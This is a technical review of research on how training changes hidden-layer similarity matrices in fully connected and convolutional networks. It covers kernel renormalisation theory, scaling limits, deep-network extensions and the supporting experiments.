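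The important difference between the two architectures is how the labels affect the change in similarity. In the fully connected case, R is proportional to K, so KR⁻¹y is a multiple of y, and the label term for inputs μ and ν involves only their two labels. In the convolutional case, R is a weighted sum of many local kernels, so R⁻¹ doesn't cancel any one of them. The change in similarity between two inputs therefore depends on the labels of all the training inputs and on which patches those inputs share with the pair.

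This mixing of labels doesn't require weight sharing. Carrying out the same derivation for a locally connected network gives

ΔK = −(1/(λ₁Nn)) Σ_i Q̄(i) K_ii [R⁻¹ − R⁻¹y yᵀR⁻¹] K_ii

and here too K_ii R⁻¹y is not a multiple of y. Measurements of ΔK therefore need the locally connected control as well.

### Does the convolutional change survive in a wide network?

Aiudi and colleagues predict that ΔK goes to zero in the proportional limit for fully connected networks but not for convolutional ones. The fully connected prediction follows from the formula. For the convolutional prediction, they write in the preprint that a "straightforward scaling analysis" shows that the bracketed term does not vanish, but they don't give the analysis. The convolutional formula also has the factor 1/N, so ΔK can stay nonzero in the limit only if the sum multiplied by this factor grows in proportion to N.

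The part without labels can't grow that fast, because R is built from the local kernels and its inverse offsets most of their size. This part lowers an input's self-similarity by at most a fraction n/N_c of its initial value. With 16 positions and 1,600 channels, that limit is 1%, and it shrinks as channels are added. The effect could last only if the number of positions grew with the number of channels, but the theory keeps the number of positions fixed.

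The label term has more room to grow. Averaged over the training inputs, its contribution to self-similarity is at most

(Λ/N) × (yᵀR⁻¹y/P)

where Λ is the largest eigenvalue of the full local kernel, a table with one row and one column for every patch of every training input. The typical off-diagonal entry, measured by its root mean square, is no larger than this. The second factor stays bounded as long as the output weights do, so Λ has to grow in proportion to N.

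Λ stays bounded for random Gaussian inputs whose dimension grows with P and an odd activation function, which is the setting the theory was built for. The typical entry of the convolutional ΔK should therefore also go to zero in this setting, though with a more complicated pattern and perhaps a larger constant than in the fully connected case. The preprint's claim on this point doesn't follow from its own formula.

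Natural images, by contrast, share strong features such as overall brightness, which produce an eigenvalue that grows with the number of images. The bound then allows a lasting change but doesn't guarantee one. For a change to last, the local kernels would have to produce large label-dependent sums that almost cancel, because the weighted total over all pairs of patches must still equal the labels. In a fully connected network, the sum equals the labels up to a constant, so this can't happen however large the eigenvalue is. A lasting difference between the two architectures is therefore possible on natural images, but it would also depend on the images and the labels.

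A matrix of weights in the renormalised kernel does not by itself make the change last. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* (Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky, 2024) describes fully connected networks with several outputs, where the renormalisation is also a matrix but the average similarity matrix changes only by order 1/N. Aiudi and colleagues saw a lasting change in their simulations of convolutional networks, but their formula can account for it only if Λ grew with the width.

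## Do experiments confirm the predicted difference?

Aiudi and colleagues measured ΔK directly by training both architectures at increasing widths. The entries of the fully connected networks' ΔK shrank quickly as the networks grew, while those of the convolutional networks' ΔK shrank slowly or not at all. This matches their prediction, but the result comes from one artificial task, and what it means depends on how they enlarged the networks and how one measures the size of ΔK. The experiments on real images mostly concern prediction errors.

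### The Gaussian experiment

Aiudi and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of hyperbolic tangent units on 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 inputs. Each input was a list of independent Gaussian numbers, 6,400 in one set of runs and 1,600 in another. A linear "teacher" labeled an input 1 if its numbers summed to more than zero and 0 otherwise. The researchers increased the width in proportion to the number of training inputs, P, to keep P per fully connected unit, or per convolutional channel, at 0.1, 1 or 10. For the 6,400-number inputs, each convolutional filter covered 400 numbers at a time, giving 16 non-overlapping patches.

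They trained about 100 networks for each setting and averaged the results. They used Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, with a strong penalty on the output weights. They trained until the loss was about 10⁻¹⁰, so the networks fitted the labels almost exactly.

Labels of 0 and 1 make the prediction for fully connected networks easy to check, because the label term in the formula for ΔK contains the product of the two inputs' labels, which is zero unless both labels are 1. For a pair with different labels, the formula reduces to −K(μ,ν)/N, so the variance of these entries should fall as 1/N². For pairs in which both inputs have the label 1, the average entry should approach zero as 1/N. For convolutional networks, Aiudi and colleagues predicted that the entries for pairs with different labels would not all vanish.

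To test this, they fitted a power of the width to the variance of those entries. An exponent of −2 means that doubling the width cuts the variance to a quarter, and an exponent of 0 means that the variance does not depend on the width.

| Input size | Training inputs per unit or channel | Exponent, fully connected | Exponent, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,400 | 0.1 | −2.01 ± 0.11 | −0.51 ± 0.03 |
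| 6,400 | 1 | −2.15 ± 0.01 | −0.20 ± 0.01 |
| 6,400 | 10 | −1.81 ± 0.05 | −0.36 ± 0.06 |
| 1,600 | 0.1 | −1.34 ± 0.23 | −0.014 ± 0.046 |
| 1,600 | 1 | −1.43 ± 0.22 | 0.008 ± 0.051 |
| 1,600 | 10 | −1.35 ± 0.13 | −0.087 ± 0.029 |

The gap between the architectures is large in every row. At the larger input size, an eightfold increase in width reduces the variance by a factor of about 40 to 90 in fully connected networks, but only 1.5 to 3 in convolutional networks. Noise from averaging over a limited number of networks is unlikely to explain the slow convolutional decline, because that noise should also shrink as channels are added.

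### What weakens the result?

At the larger input size, the convolutional variance still shrinks as width increases, and the three exponents differ from zero by much more than their stated errors. If the decline continued at the same rate, the variance would vanish in an infinitely wide network, but four widths are too few to tell a continuing decline from one that levels off. At the smaller input size, the convolutional variance is nearly constant, as predicted, but the fully connected exponents are around −1.4, not the predicted −2. The theory assumes that the input size grows with P, and in these runs P eventually equals the input size, which may be why the fit is worse.

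The fixed input size also matters for the convolutional result. The formula allows a lasting change only if Λ, the largest eigenvalue of the full local kernel, grows in proportion to the width, which it would not do if the patches grew along with P. In the experiment the patches kept their size of 400 numbers while the number of patches in the training set rose from 3,200 to 25,600. For q Gaussian patches of M numbers each, a standard result on random matrices puts the largest eigenvalue of their covariances at about

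(1 + √(q/M))²

This gives about 15 for the smallest training set and 81 for the largest. The hyperbolic tangent multiplies both values by nearly the same factor, so Λ grows about 5.5-fold while the width grows eightfold. If the other factor in the bound on ΔK stays constant, the bound on the variance falls by about half, while the measured decline is between one-third and two-thirds. The close match may be partly luck, since a bound only limits how large the change can be. It still suggests that the slow decline is compatible with the formula, but for a reason that would disappear in the limit for which Aiudi and colleagues built the theory. If the patches stayed at 400 numbers and P kept growing, the bound would level off above zero.

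(This calculation includes the factor 1/n that is missing from the preprint's formula. Pacelli (2023), in *A data-agnostic statistical mechanics approach for studying deep neural networks*, a doctoral thesis that reports the same experiments, includes it too. The factor doesn't affect the exponents, because the number of patches is fixed.)

The fits for the average change between inputs with the label 1 are less reliable. For fully connected networks, four of the six exponents lie between −1.28 and −0.98, close to the predicted −1. The other two are printed as 1.22 and 1.15, which would mean the change grows with width. Aiudi and colleagues say that this average shrinks, so the minus signs were probably left out by mistake. For convolutional networks, the exponents at the larger input size are −1.21, −1.05 and 1.00, with errors of 0.35 to 0.41. At the smaller size, all three are −0.9, with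 errors of 2.8 or 2.9, so they carry almost no information.

If the positive convolutional value is also a misprint, the average change shrinks at about the same rate in both architectures. Only the spread of the entries around their average would then persist in the convolutional networks. That would still be a real difference, but weaker evidence that the convolutional layer has made inputs with the same label more alike.

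Another concern is that the experiment matches the networks by channels, not hidden units. With 1,600 training inputs and a ratio of 1, the fully connected network has 1,600 hidden units, while the convolutional one has 1,600 channels at 16 positions, or 25,600 hidden units. This makes it hard to compare the sizes of the changes, but it doesn't explain the difference in exponents. A convolutional network with ten training inputs per channel has 1.6 hidden units per training input, close to the fully connected network's one, yet its exponent is −0.36 and the fully connected network's is −2.15.

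The teacher may also favour convolution. It gives every number in the input the same weight, so one filter that adds up its patch is useful at all 16 positions. A shared filter would be much less useful if the teacher's weights in each patch were unrelated. In the theory with linear units, such a teacher would also leave the weights Q̄(i,j) for pairs of different positions close to zero, at least to first order. The choice of teacher makes no difference to the fully connected network, because the Gaussian inputs have the same distribution in every direction. Repeating the experiment with unrelated teacher weights would show how much of the lasting change depends on the task.

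The experiment also doesn't fully establish what causes the difference. Aiudi and colleagues trained the networks with Adam, which doesn't sample from the Bayesian distribution that their theory assumes. They take the agreement as a sign that the theory is useful beyond its formal setting. That is reasonable for the broad pattern, but using Adam makes the experiment a less direct test of the formula. They also didn't train a locally connected network, whose ΔK mixes the labels of different inputs too, so the experiment can't separate the effect of weight sharing from that of locality.

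### "No change" depends on the norm

Aiudi and colleagues conclude that the change in a fully connected network's representations is a finite-size effect, meaning that it disappears as the network and the training set grow together. The formula for ΔK implies that the change disappears in the individual entries of the similarity matrix but not in the matrix as a whole.

Suppose that P = N, half the labels are 1 and the other half are 0, and λ₁/Q̄ is 1. The formula then gives

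ΔK = −K/N + y yᵀ/N

Two different inputs with the label 1 have an initial similarity near zero, so their similarity changes by about 1/N. To measure the change along the direction of the labels, we can use yᵀKy/yᵀy. For labels of 0 and 1, this ratio is the sum of all the entries between inputs with the label 1, divided by the number of such inputs. The label term changes it by

yᵀ(y yᵀ/N)y / yᵀy = yᵀy/N = (P/2)/N = 0.5

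Each row has N/2 entries that increase by 1/N, so their sum increases by 0.5 at any width. The other term, −K/N, changes the ratio by only 1/N of its initial value. That initial value is about 0.4 for hyperbolic tangent units and these Gaussian inputs, so training more than doubles the ratio at every width in this example.

The table compares three ways to measure the label term for an input size of 6,400. All the figures are calculated from the formula, not measured.

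| Width (N = P) | Change in one entry between inputs with the label 1 | Frobenius norm of the change, relative to K | Change in yᵀKy/yᵀy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.005 | 9% | 0.5 |
| 1,600 | 0.0006 | 3% | 0.5 |

The uncentred cosine between the matrices before and after training would be about 0.996 at the smaller width and 0.9996 at the larger one. A researcher relying on that score would conclude that wider networks learn less.

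The derivation by Li and colleagues supports the form of the label term, because their correction of order 1/N also lies entirely in the label directions.

The measurements of Aiudi and colleagues also suggest this. The change in yᵀKy/yᵀy equals the average change between inputs with the label 1, times the number of those inputs. That number grows in proportion to the width N, so the product stays constant if the average falls as 1/N. With ten training inputs per unit, the fitted exponents are −0.98 (size 6,400) and −1.00 (size 1,600), which imply almost no decline in the product. With fewer training inputs per unit, the exponents are between −1.15 and −1.28 after correcting two apparent misprints. The change along the labels would then fall by roughly a quarter to a half over the eightfold range of widths.

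The experiment is therefore good evidence that the entries of ΔK behave differently in the two architectures, at least on this task, but it doesn't show that wide fully connected networks learn nothing about the labels. A better comparison would report the change along the labels for both architectures, along with the histogram of entries.

### Test loss on cars and planes

If convolutional networks can reweight pairs of patches, they might predict better at finite width than at infinite width. Aiudi and colleagues tested this on 500 photographs of cars and planes from CIFAR-10, which they converted to greyscale at 28 by 28 pixels. They used non-overlapping filters of several sizes, up to 28 by 28, which makes the network fully connected.

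This time, the training was closer to the theory. It used Langevin dynamics, which adds a small amount of random noise to every gradient step, so that after enough steps the network visits different weights with about the probabilities that the Bayesian distribution assigns to them. The networks needed about a million steps to settle, and the runs lasted five million.

The test loss consists of a bias, which is the squared error of the average prediction, and a variance, which measures how much the predictions differ between trained networks. Aiudi and colleagues put a strong penalty on the output weights, which makes the variance small, so the loss is mostly bias. Q̄ cancels out of the average prediction in the fully connected theory but not in the convolutional one, so only the convolutional bias should depend on the width.

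The results fit the prediction. The fully connected network's test loss fell steadily with width and was lowest when there were about as many units as training images. Convolutional networks with 14-by-14 and 7-by-7 filters had the lowest loss with about 50 filters. With more filters, their loss rose toward the infinite-width value.

This is better evidence than the Gaussian experiment gave that the architectures differ in a way that matters for real images. It is only indirect evidence about the similarity matrix, because the renormalised kernel can change while the hidden activations barely do. The agreement is also only qualitative, and the experiment again included no locally connected network. The theory gives such a network a separate weight for each patch, which could lower the bias without weight sharing.

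Pacelli expects local kernel renormalisation to improve predictions only when the data have local spatial correlations, as images do. The Gaussian inputs have none, so the lasting spread in their convolutional ΔK should not count as evidence of better predictions. So far, the evidence that the similarity matrix changes and the evidence that this change is beneficial come from different tasks.

### The earlier comparison of finite and infinite networks

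The contrast that the theory is meant to explain comes largely from *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020), a study by a team at Google. The study compared trained networks with their infinite-width kernels on all of CIFAR-10. All the networks used rectifiers. The fully connected networks had three layers of 2,048 units, and the convolutional networks had eight layers of 512 channels, which were either flattened or pooled before the output.

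With a small learning rate and no penalty on the weights, the infinite fully connected network predicted better than the finite one. The same was true of the convolutional network without pooling, but with pooling, the finite version predicted better. This distinction matters because the theory of Aiudi and colleagues describes a convolutional network without pooling, which behaves like the fully connected one in the simplest comparison.

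Changing the training method then separated the two. Large learning rates, weight penalties and early stopping were not enough to make the fully connected network perform as well as its kernel. Averaging the predictions of several networks did, which suggests that the finite networks had performed worse mainly because their predictions varied from one random start to the next. This fits well with the later theory, in which a single factor Q̄ affects the variance of the predictions but not their average.

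With a weight penalty alone, the convolutional network without pooling was also less accurate than its kernel. Adding early stopping raised its accuracy by a further 10 to 15 percentage points, above that of the kernel. The benefit was largest at a moderate width, much as in the cars-and-planes experiment, where about 50 filters worked best. However, these results match the theory only partly, because early stopping leaves some training error, while the zero-temperature theory assumes that the network fits every label.

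Lee and colleagues also tested whether the network used weight sharing. When a convolutional layer shares its weights, shifting an image shifts its activations in the same way, so a network that exploits this should lose less accuracy on shifted or cropped test images. As the shifts grew, a wide convolutional network without pooling lost accuracy as fast as a fully connected network, while a narrow one trained with a weight penalty lost it much more slowly. They conjectured that weight sharing helps such a network only when it is far from its infinite-width limit.

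This supports the general idea of Aiudi and colleagues, and it comes closer to testing the mechanism than accuracy alone does. But the study did not compare hidden representations, and the networks that benefited differed from the others in both width and training method.

### From one hidden layer to ten

In May 2026, Baglioni and colleagues extended the theory to deep networks. This is difficult because each layer's similarity matrix is random and depends on the one below. In a linear network, a layer's similarity matrix, given the one below, follows a Wishart distribution, which is the distribution of GGᵀ when the columns of G are independent Gaussian vectors. In nonlinear networks, the matrices don't follow this distribution exactly, but the "equivalent Wishart ansatz" assumes that their fluctuations can be treated as Wishart when predicting outputs.

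Under this assumption, each of the L hidden layers contributes one random number q, which before training has the same distribution as Q̄ in a network with one hidden layer. The fully connected renormalised kernel is the deep infinite-width kernel multiplied by

Q = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_L

Before training, the probability that Q is close to a value y other than 1 decreases with width roughly as exp(−N I(y)), where

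I(y) = (L/2)(y^(1/L) − 1) − ½ log y

Doubling the kernel (y = 2) gives I ≈ 0.15 for one hidden layer and 0.025 for five. A deep network can therefore reach a large rescaling much more easily than a shallow one, because each layer only has to contribute a small part. But in this theory, training a fully connected network of any depth rescales the whole kernel by one factor without changing its pattern.

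In a deep convolutional network, a matrix replaces each q. Together, these matrices again give a matrix of weights for pairs of positions, now in the last convolutional layer. The difference between the architectures therefore carries over to deep networks if the ansatz holds.

Baglioni and colleagues tested the ansatz itself by drawing 5,000 random samples of Q from untrained fully connected networks with one, three and five hidden layers. For photographs, handwritten digits and Gaussian inputs, the distribution of Q approached the predicted one as the networks and datasets grew.

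They then compared the predicted training and test losses with those measured in Bayesian sampling experiments. The networks had 200 units per layer, up to about ten hidden layers and as many as 2.5 training examples per unit. The infinite-width theory became less accurate with depth, while the new theory followed the measured losses closely in most cases. For rectifier networks, it also correctly predicted that finite width would change the loss in one direction for shallow networks and in the other for deeper ones, a reversal that a small correction proportional to depth could not produce.

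Baglioni and colleagues found two systematic deviations, both in deep networks with many training examples per unit. With Gaussian inputs and 2.5 examples per unit, the predictions were very good for one hidden layer but became gradually worse as layers were added. For networks with an S-shaped activation function, the error in the predicted test loss was at most 5 to 8%. Predictions for the digits and photographs had no comparable problem at the same ratio and the depths tested.

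The other deviation was a sudden drop in both training and test loss below the predicted values, in rectifier networks with six or more layers trained on cars and planes. The networks first spent a long time, sometimes millions of steps, in a state that matched the theory, and then moved to one with lower loss. Baglioni and colleagues never saw a network move back, and they know of no mechanism that explains the drop. It is probably not an artefact of the sampler or of small network size, because four sampling methods gave the same result and the drop became sharper in larger networks. In this regime, deep fully connected networks reach solutions that a rescaled kernel doesn't describe.

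The evidence for convolutional networks is much more limited. It comes only from the networks with one hidden layer that learned to classify handwritten digits. These networks had two or four patches, and the theory predicted their losses well. Baglioni and colleagues derived the formula for deep convolutional networks but did not test it, so the claim that the architectural difference persists with depth is still theoretical.

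Nearly all of these tests measure prediction error. The check of the ansatz uses the similarity matrices of untrained networks, but reduces them to a single number. The study's only similarity matrix from a trained network is for a fully connected one with a different output scaling. The study therefore strengthens the case for the renormalised kernel, especially in fully connected networks, but does not test the formula for ΔK in either architecture.

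## Do fully connected networks really keep their initial similarity matrix?

Fully connected networks keep their initial similarity matrix only under certain conditions, and only in the sense that each individual entry changes little. Aiudi and colleagues predict that training changes each entry by only about 1/N, assuming standard scaling, a single output, one hidden layer, and a training set that grows no faster than the width. Most practical networks violate at least one of these conditions, and changing the output scaling alone is enough to invalidate the prediction.

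### Dividing the output by the width

Mean-field scaling multiplies the output sum by 1/N instead of 1/√N, where N is the network's width. In *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024) calculate how this affects fully connected networks when the width, the input size and the number of training inputs P all grow together.

To fit the labels y, a network with one hidden layer now needs

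(1/N) Σ_i a_i φ_i = y

where a_i is the output weight of unit i and φ_i is the list of its activations on the training inputs. Before training, the products a_i φ_i have random signs, so their average is only about 1/√N. To raise it to the size of the labels, a typical unit has to shift by an amount that doesn't shrink with width, unlike the small shifts that are enough under standard scaling. The entries of the similarity matrix therefore also change by an amount that doesn't shrink.

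For linear networks the result is exact in this limit. With L hidden layers, the similarity matrix of layer ℓ after training is

K_ℓ = K₀ + σ_a^(2(L−ℓ)) Y U^(−(L−ℓ+1)) Yᵀ

Here K₀ is the similarity matrix of the inputs themselves, Y is the table of labels with one column per output, and σ_a² is the variance of the output weights before training. U is the covariance of the output weights after training, which follows from U^(L+1) = σ_a^(2L) YᵀK₀⁻¹Y. In the last hidden layer, the factor σ_a drops out:

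K_L = K₀ + Y U⁻¹ Yᵀ

The initial matrix is still there, but training has added a label-aligned part of order one.

One example is a network with one hidden layer of 500 linear units, trained on 500 orthogonal inputs, each with a self-similarity of 1 and a label of 1 or −1. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky set σ_a² to 1/P here, which makes U equal to 1. The standard-scaling column comes from the earlier formula for ΔK.

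| Pair of inputs | Before training | After, standard scaling | After, mean-field scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| An input with itself | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Same label | 0 | 0.002 | 1 |
| Opposite labels | 0 | −0.002 | −1 |

With the same architecture, inputs and labels, the uncentred cosine between the similarity matrices before and after training is 0.999 with standard scaling and 0.09 with mean-field scaling.

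The size of the effect also depends on the penalty on the output weights. If σ_a² stayed at 1 instead of shrinking as P grows, the output weights would grow during training and partly undo the mean-field scaling. The entries for inputs with the same label would then rise to about 0.04 in this example, which is still about twenty times the change under standard scaling. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky acknowledge that, as far as they know, a penalty that depends on dataset size is not common in practice.

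Hidden-layer kernels adapt to the data by degrees, depending on how the output is scaled. *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks* (2024) finds that scaling down the output makes the kernels of all three hidden layers adapt more strongly, although only the output layer is rescaled. A smaller output leaves a larger error, and the error signal drives the change in the layers below.

### Digits and photographs

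Van Meegen and Sompolinsky tested the theory on 100 images of the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 2. They used linear units, S-shaped units and rectifiers, with 100 units per layer. In all three cases, the last layer's similarity matrix on 100 new images had clear blocks for the three digits. (The units produce these blocks in different ways depending on the activation function, which the matrix doesn't show.)

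The results were worse on CIFAR-10. After training on 100 photographs from three classes, groups of S-shaped units responded to particular classes in the training images, but this pattern disappeared on test images and the test error was high. A network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, trained on all 50,000 images and ten classes, reached 45% accuracy, and the pattern carried over to test images to varying degrees.

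The linear theory explains why the choice of probe inputs matters so much here. For new inputs, the network's average predictions replace the labels in the learned part of the matrix. With one output and one hidden layer, the similarity of two new inputs x and x′ rises by f(x)f(x′)/U. Test images can therefore form blocks only as clear as the predictions are accurate, while training images form them even if the labels are random.

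### Which architectures need mean-field scaling?

Seroussi, Naveh and Ringel (2023) compare the two architectures more directly in *Separation of scales and a thermodynamic description of feature learning in some CNNs*. They define a number χ that measures how far a trained network's kernel departs from its infinite-width value. It is proportional to the training error times P², divided by the number of units or channels, where P is the number of training examples. When χ is about 1 or more, the network is learning features strongly. Because of the P² factor, a width that keeps χ small for one training set may be far too small for a larger one.

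They calculated the width at which χ reaches 1 in the networks they studied. With standard scaling, this width was of order one (only a handful of units) for fully connected networks and large for convolutional networks. It was also large for fully connected networks with mean-field scaling. These results support the contrast Aiudi and colleagues describe, but only for standard scaling.

Their simulations cover two of these three cases. The first used fully connected networks with two hidden layers, mean-field scaling and labels from a small teacher network. After training, the variance of the first-layer weights along the teacher's direction was two to three times its infinite-width value, while the variance along the other directions had not changed. The second used a convolutional network with standard scaling, one hidden layer and 20 non-overlapping patches, essentially the design of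 Aiudi and colleagues. With hundreds of channels, the theory matched the network's predictions well, even where the network's root-mean-square test error was about half that of the infinite-width network.

This is good evidence that convolutional networks of realistic width can learn features without mean-field scaling. However, the teacher in the convolutional experiment applied one filter to every patch, so the task suited weight sharing by design. Seroussi and colleagues also measured filters and predictions. Changing the filters alters the similarities between patches, but they did not report similarity matrices for the two architectures side by side.

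### More layers and more outputs

Adding layers can make learning visible even with standard scaling. Li and colleagues give the average similarity matrix of layer ℓ after training as

K_ℓ ≈ K_ℓ(∞) + (1/N) Y G_ℓ Yᵀ

where K_ℓ(∞) is the infinite-width kernel and G_ℓ is a small matrix with one row and column per output. The learned part is of order 1/N in every layer. What changes with depth is the initial matrix. If the weights have variance σ², each layer multiplies the initial similarities by roughly σ², so after ℓ layers they are proportional to σ^(2(ℓ+1)). The learned part stays proportional to σ², because it comes from fitting the labels, and the labels don't shrink from layer to layer.

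The learned part is therefore about 1/(Nσ^(2ℓ)) times the size of the initial matrix. With a width of 1,000 and σ = 0.2, and ignoring constants, this ratio is 0.025 in the first layer, 0.6 in the second and 16 in the third. The entries of ΔK would be tiny in all three layers, but scores that ignore scale, such as CKA, would show a large change in the third. Whether such a network "keeps" its initial matrix depends on whether one measures absolute or relative change.

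Li and colleagues illustrate this with a rectifier network with four hidden layers, trained simultaneously to recognise four handwritten digits and to tell even from odd. The learned blocks became clearer with depth, and the two large blocks for even and odd digits stood out most in the deeper layers. With several outputs, G_ℓ can combine the labels differently in each layer, whereas with a single output the learned part can only separate inputs by one set of labels.

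A fully connected network with several outputs is still less flexible than a convolutional one. Bassetti and colleagues describe how the single factor Q̄ in the renormalised kernel becomes a matrix with one row and column per output. The covariance between output r on input μ and output s on input ν is then Q̄(r,s) times K(μ,ν), and the kernel entry K(μ,ν) is the same for every pair of outputs. Training can change how the outputs relate to each other, but it can't weight some parts of the image more than others, which it can do in the convolutional theory.

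Even a change of order 1/N can greatly affect predictions. Li and colleagues compared trained rectifier networks with networks of the same width whose hidden weights stayed random and only the output weights learned. The error of the random networks diverged when there were as many training inputs as units, because fitting the labels then required enormous output weights. A small shift towards the labels in every hidden unit prevented this divergence in the trained networks, which performed about as well as the infinite-width network. So although the hidden layer of a wide network looks almost random entry by entry, one can't replace it with a random layer.

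### Kernels that adapt to the data

If the similarity matrix changes by an amount of order one, the infinite-width kernel can no longer describe the network. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) derives kernels to replace it, for both fully connected and convolutional networks. The derivation uses a form of mean-field scaling with an adjustable strength γ₀. As γ₀ approaches zero, the kernel stays at its initial value.

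They obtain two kernels, one for each type of training. The first describes networks trained with random noise until they sample from a Bayesian distribution. Its predictions are

f(x) = Φ(x)ᵀ [Φ + rI]⁻¹ y

where Φ is the last layer's similarity matrix after training, Φ(x) lists the similarities between a new input x and the training inputs, and r depends on the noise and the weight penalty. In this limit, the similarity matrix is itself the kernel that makes the predictions, unlike in the theory of Aiudi and colleagues. The second kernel describes gradient descent with a weight penalty and no noise, and combines the similarities of activations with those of gradients.

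For nonlinear networks, one has to find Φ numerically. Linear networks with orthogonal inputs allow a simple calculation. If the labels have length 1 and there is no noise, the similarity along the label direction, c = yᵀΦy, starts at 1 and ends at the solution of

c = (1 + γ₀²/c)^L

With one hidden layer, c rises to 1.08 for γ₀ = 0.3 and to 1.62 for γ₀ = 1. With eight layers and γ₀ = 4, c grows by a factor of about 1.5 per layer and reaches about 30 in the last layer. For that depth and γ₀, Lauditi and colleagues found that the predicted matrices matched those of a network with about 1,000 units per layer.

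They also compared the theory with networks trained on photographs from CIFAR-10:

- For fully connected networks with one hidden layer of 5,000 units, trained to tell planes from cars, the predicted similarity matrices closely matched the measured ones. Both grouped 100 images by class, more clearly as γ₀ increased.
- The test loss of these networks was lower than that of the fixed kernels when there was enough data. With few training images, the fixed kernels could do better, because the adapted features overfitted.
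- In a fully connected rectifier network with five hidden layers and 1,000 training images, the similarity matrices became more aligned with the labels as γ₀ increased, starting with the last layer.

The agreement for the five-layer network is weaker evidence than it looks, because Lauditi and colleagues saved time by starting their solver from the trained network's own matrices with some noise added. The result shows that the measured matrices are a stable solution of the equations, but not that solving the equations from the data alone would produce them.

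Their comparison of the architectures used a convolutional network with filters of size 8 and a stride of 8. The theory closely matched the test loss of both architectures at a width of about 1,000. With the same γ₀, the convolutional network did better on large training sets. Since both networks could learn features, this advantage can't come simply from a fully connected layer that stays fixed. It may come from the patches, from how training changes their similarities, or from both, but test loss alone isn't enough to tell which.

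### Does the average prediction change?

Lauditi and colleagues disagree with earlier work on how feature learning affects predictions. They say that Aiudi and colleagues, van Meegen and Sompolinsky, and others claim it changes only the variance, leaving a network's average prediction the same as with a fixed kernel. In Lauditi and colleagues' own theory and experiments, the fixed kernel did not describe the predictions well. They point out that they make the width infinite first, for a fixed training set, whereas the other studies increase width and training set size together.

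Their description of the earlier work is too broad. Aiudi and colleagues make this claim for fully connected networks but not for convolutional ones. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky prove it only for linear networks. With S-shaped units, they found a slightly better average prediction, though most of the improvement came from lower variance.

For linear networks, a short calculation shows how a large change in the similarity matrix can leave the average prediction alone. *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* (2025) describes this equivalence for one hidden layer with mean-field scaling. Let K be the initial kernel, K′ the adapted one, and ε = (K′ + rI)⁻¹y the training errors divided by r. Training adds a part that points along Kε:

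K′ = K + c (Kε)(Kε)ᵀ

where c is now just a positive constant. Multiplying by ε gives K′ε = qKε, with q = 1 + c εᵀKε. The equation (K′ + rI)ε = y therefore becomes (qK + rI)ε = y, which is the equation for the initial kernel multiplied by q. The prediction for a new input gains the same factor, so the adapted kernel predicts exactly what the rescaled one does. Without noise, r is zero and q cancels, which leaves the prediction of the original kernel.

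With noise, rescaling the kernel does change predictions, and by different amounts for different patterns in the data. The kernel fits a pattern with eigenvalue λ to a fraction qλ/(qλ + r) of its full size. If r = 1, doubling q from 1 to 2 raises this fraction from 0.91 to 0.95 for a pattern with eigenvalue 10, and from 0.09 to 0.17 for one with eigenvalue 0.1. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) describes this as a change in the effective regularisation of each pattern, which neither rotates the feature directions nor changes their relative sizes.

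Rubin, Fischer and colleagues (2025) connect the two views in *From Kernels to Features*, with a theory that covers standard scaling, mean-field scaling and everything in between. They find that rescaling the kernel is enough to predict the average output of a linear network at any of these scalings, but not to describe the features. In both linear and nonlinear networks, the adapted kernel changes more in some directions than in others, which a single factor can't reproduce. So a correct prediction from a rescaled kernel isn't evidence that the similarity matrix has kept its initial pattern.

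The dispute is then mostly about nonlinear networks with mean-field scaling. For these networks, Lauditi and colleagues have the stronger evidence that the average prediction can improve. One of the fixed kernels in their plane-and-car experiment makes a deterministic prediction, so it has no variance to reduce, and the adapted kernels still did better on larger training sets. The order of the limits is probably not the whole explanation, because van Meegen and Sompolinsky let the data grow with the width and still saw a small improvement with S-shaped units.

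The experiment lacks a rescaled kernel for comparison, so some of the gain could come from better regularisation rather than new feature directions. Comparing only with the infinite-width kernel can lead researchers to attribute to directional learning an improvement that a single scaling factor would explain. Baglioni and colleagues recommend using the rescaled kernel as the baseline in such tests because, in their experiments with standard scaling, it accounts for most of the gap between finite and infinite networks.

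### Fully connected networks that learn local filters

All these theories start from a fully connected layer that doesn't take the positions of its inputs into account, but such a layer can learn to do so from the right data. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, trained fully connected networks whose units came to resemble convolutional filters.

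They generated artificial images of 28 by 28 pixels. Each started as a smooth random pattern z, drawn from a Gaussian distribution that is the same at every location and wraps around at the edges. An S-shaped function ψ then pushed the pixel values towards two extremes:

x = ψ(gz)/Z(g)

The gain g controls how sharp the edges between light and dark regions are, and Z(g) keeps each pixel's variance at 1. The only difference between the two classes was that correlations between pixels reached twice as far in one as in the other.

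The network had 100 hidden units, and its output was simply their average, which is a form of mean-field scaling. It classified more than 98% of images correctly. About half of its units developed localised filters, with large weights in one small region of the image and almost none elsewhere. The other half developed wave-like patterns across the whole image. To measure localisation, Ingrosso and Goldt used the ratio

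Σ_i w_i⁴ / (Σ_i w_i²)²

which is 1 for a unit that uses a single pixel and 1/784 for one that weighs all the pixels equally.

As a control, they trained the same network on Gaussian images that had exactly the same correlations between pairs of pixels but no sharp edges. Accuracy was only slightly lower, but no unit developed a localised filter. The localised filters must therefore come from statistics beyond pairwise correlations.

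In a simplified model with a single unit, pairwise correlations and the fourth-order cumulant both change the weights. The cumulant is the part of the correlations among four pixels that pairwise correlations can't explain, and it is zero for Gaussian data. When Ingrosso and Goldt kept only the Gaussian part, the filter never became localised, whatever the gain.

The local filters also resembled one another and together covered the whole input. In a one-dimensional version of the task, they closely matched the filters of a convolutional network trained on the same data. So the fully connected network had approximately learned both convolutional properties, locality and weight sharing.

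Ingrosso and Goldt did not compute similarity matrices, but the effect of these filters can be inferred from the definition. If a fully connected layer had one copy of each filter at every position, its similarity matrix would equal the flattened matrix of a convolutional layer with the same filters, because the order of the units doesn't matter. The real network's matrix would match only partly, since half of its units stayed spread out. Still, training would have changed which inputs have similar representations in a way that depends on local regions of the image and not just on the labels.

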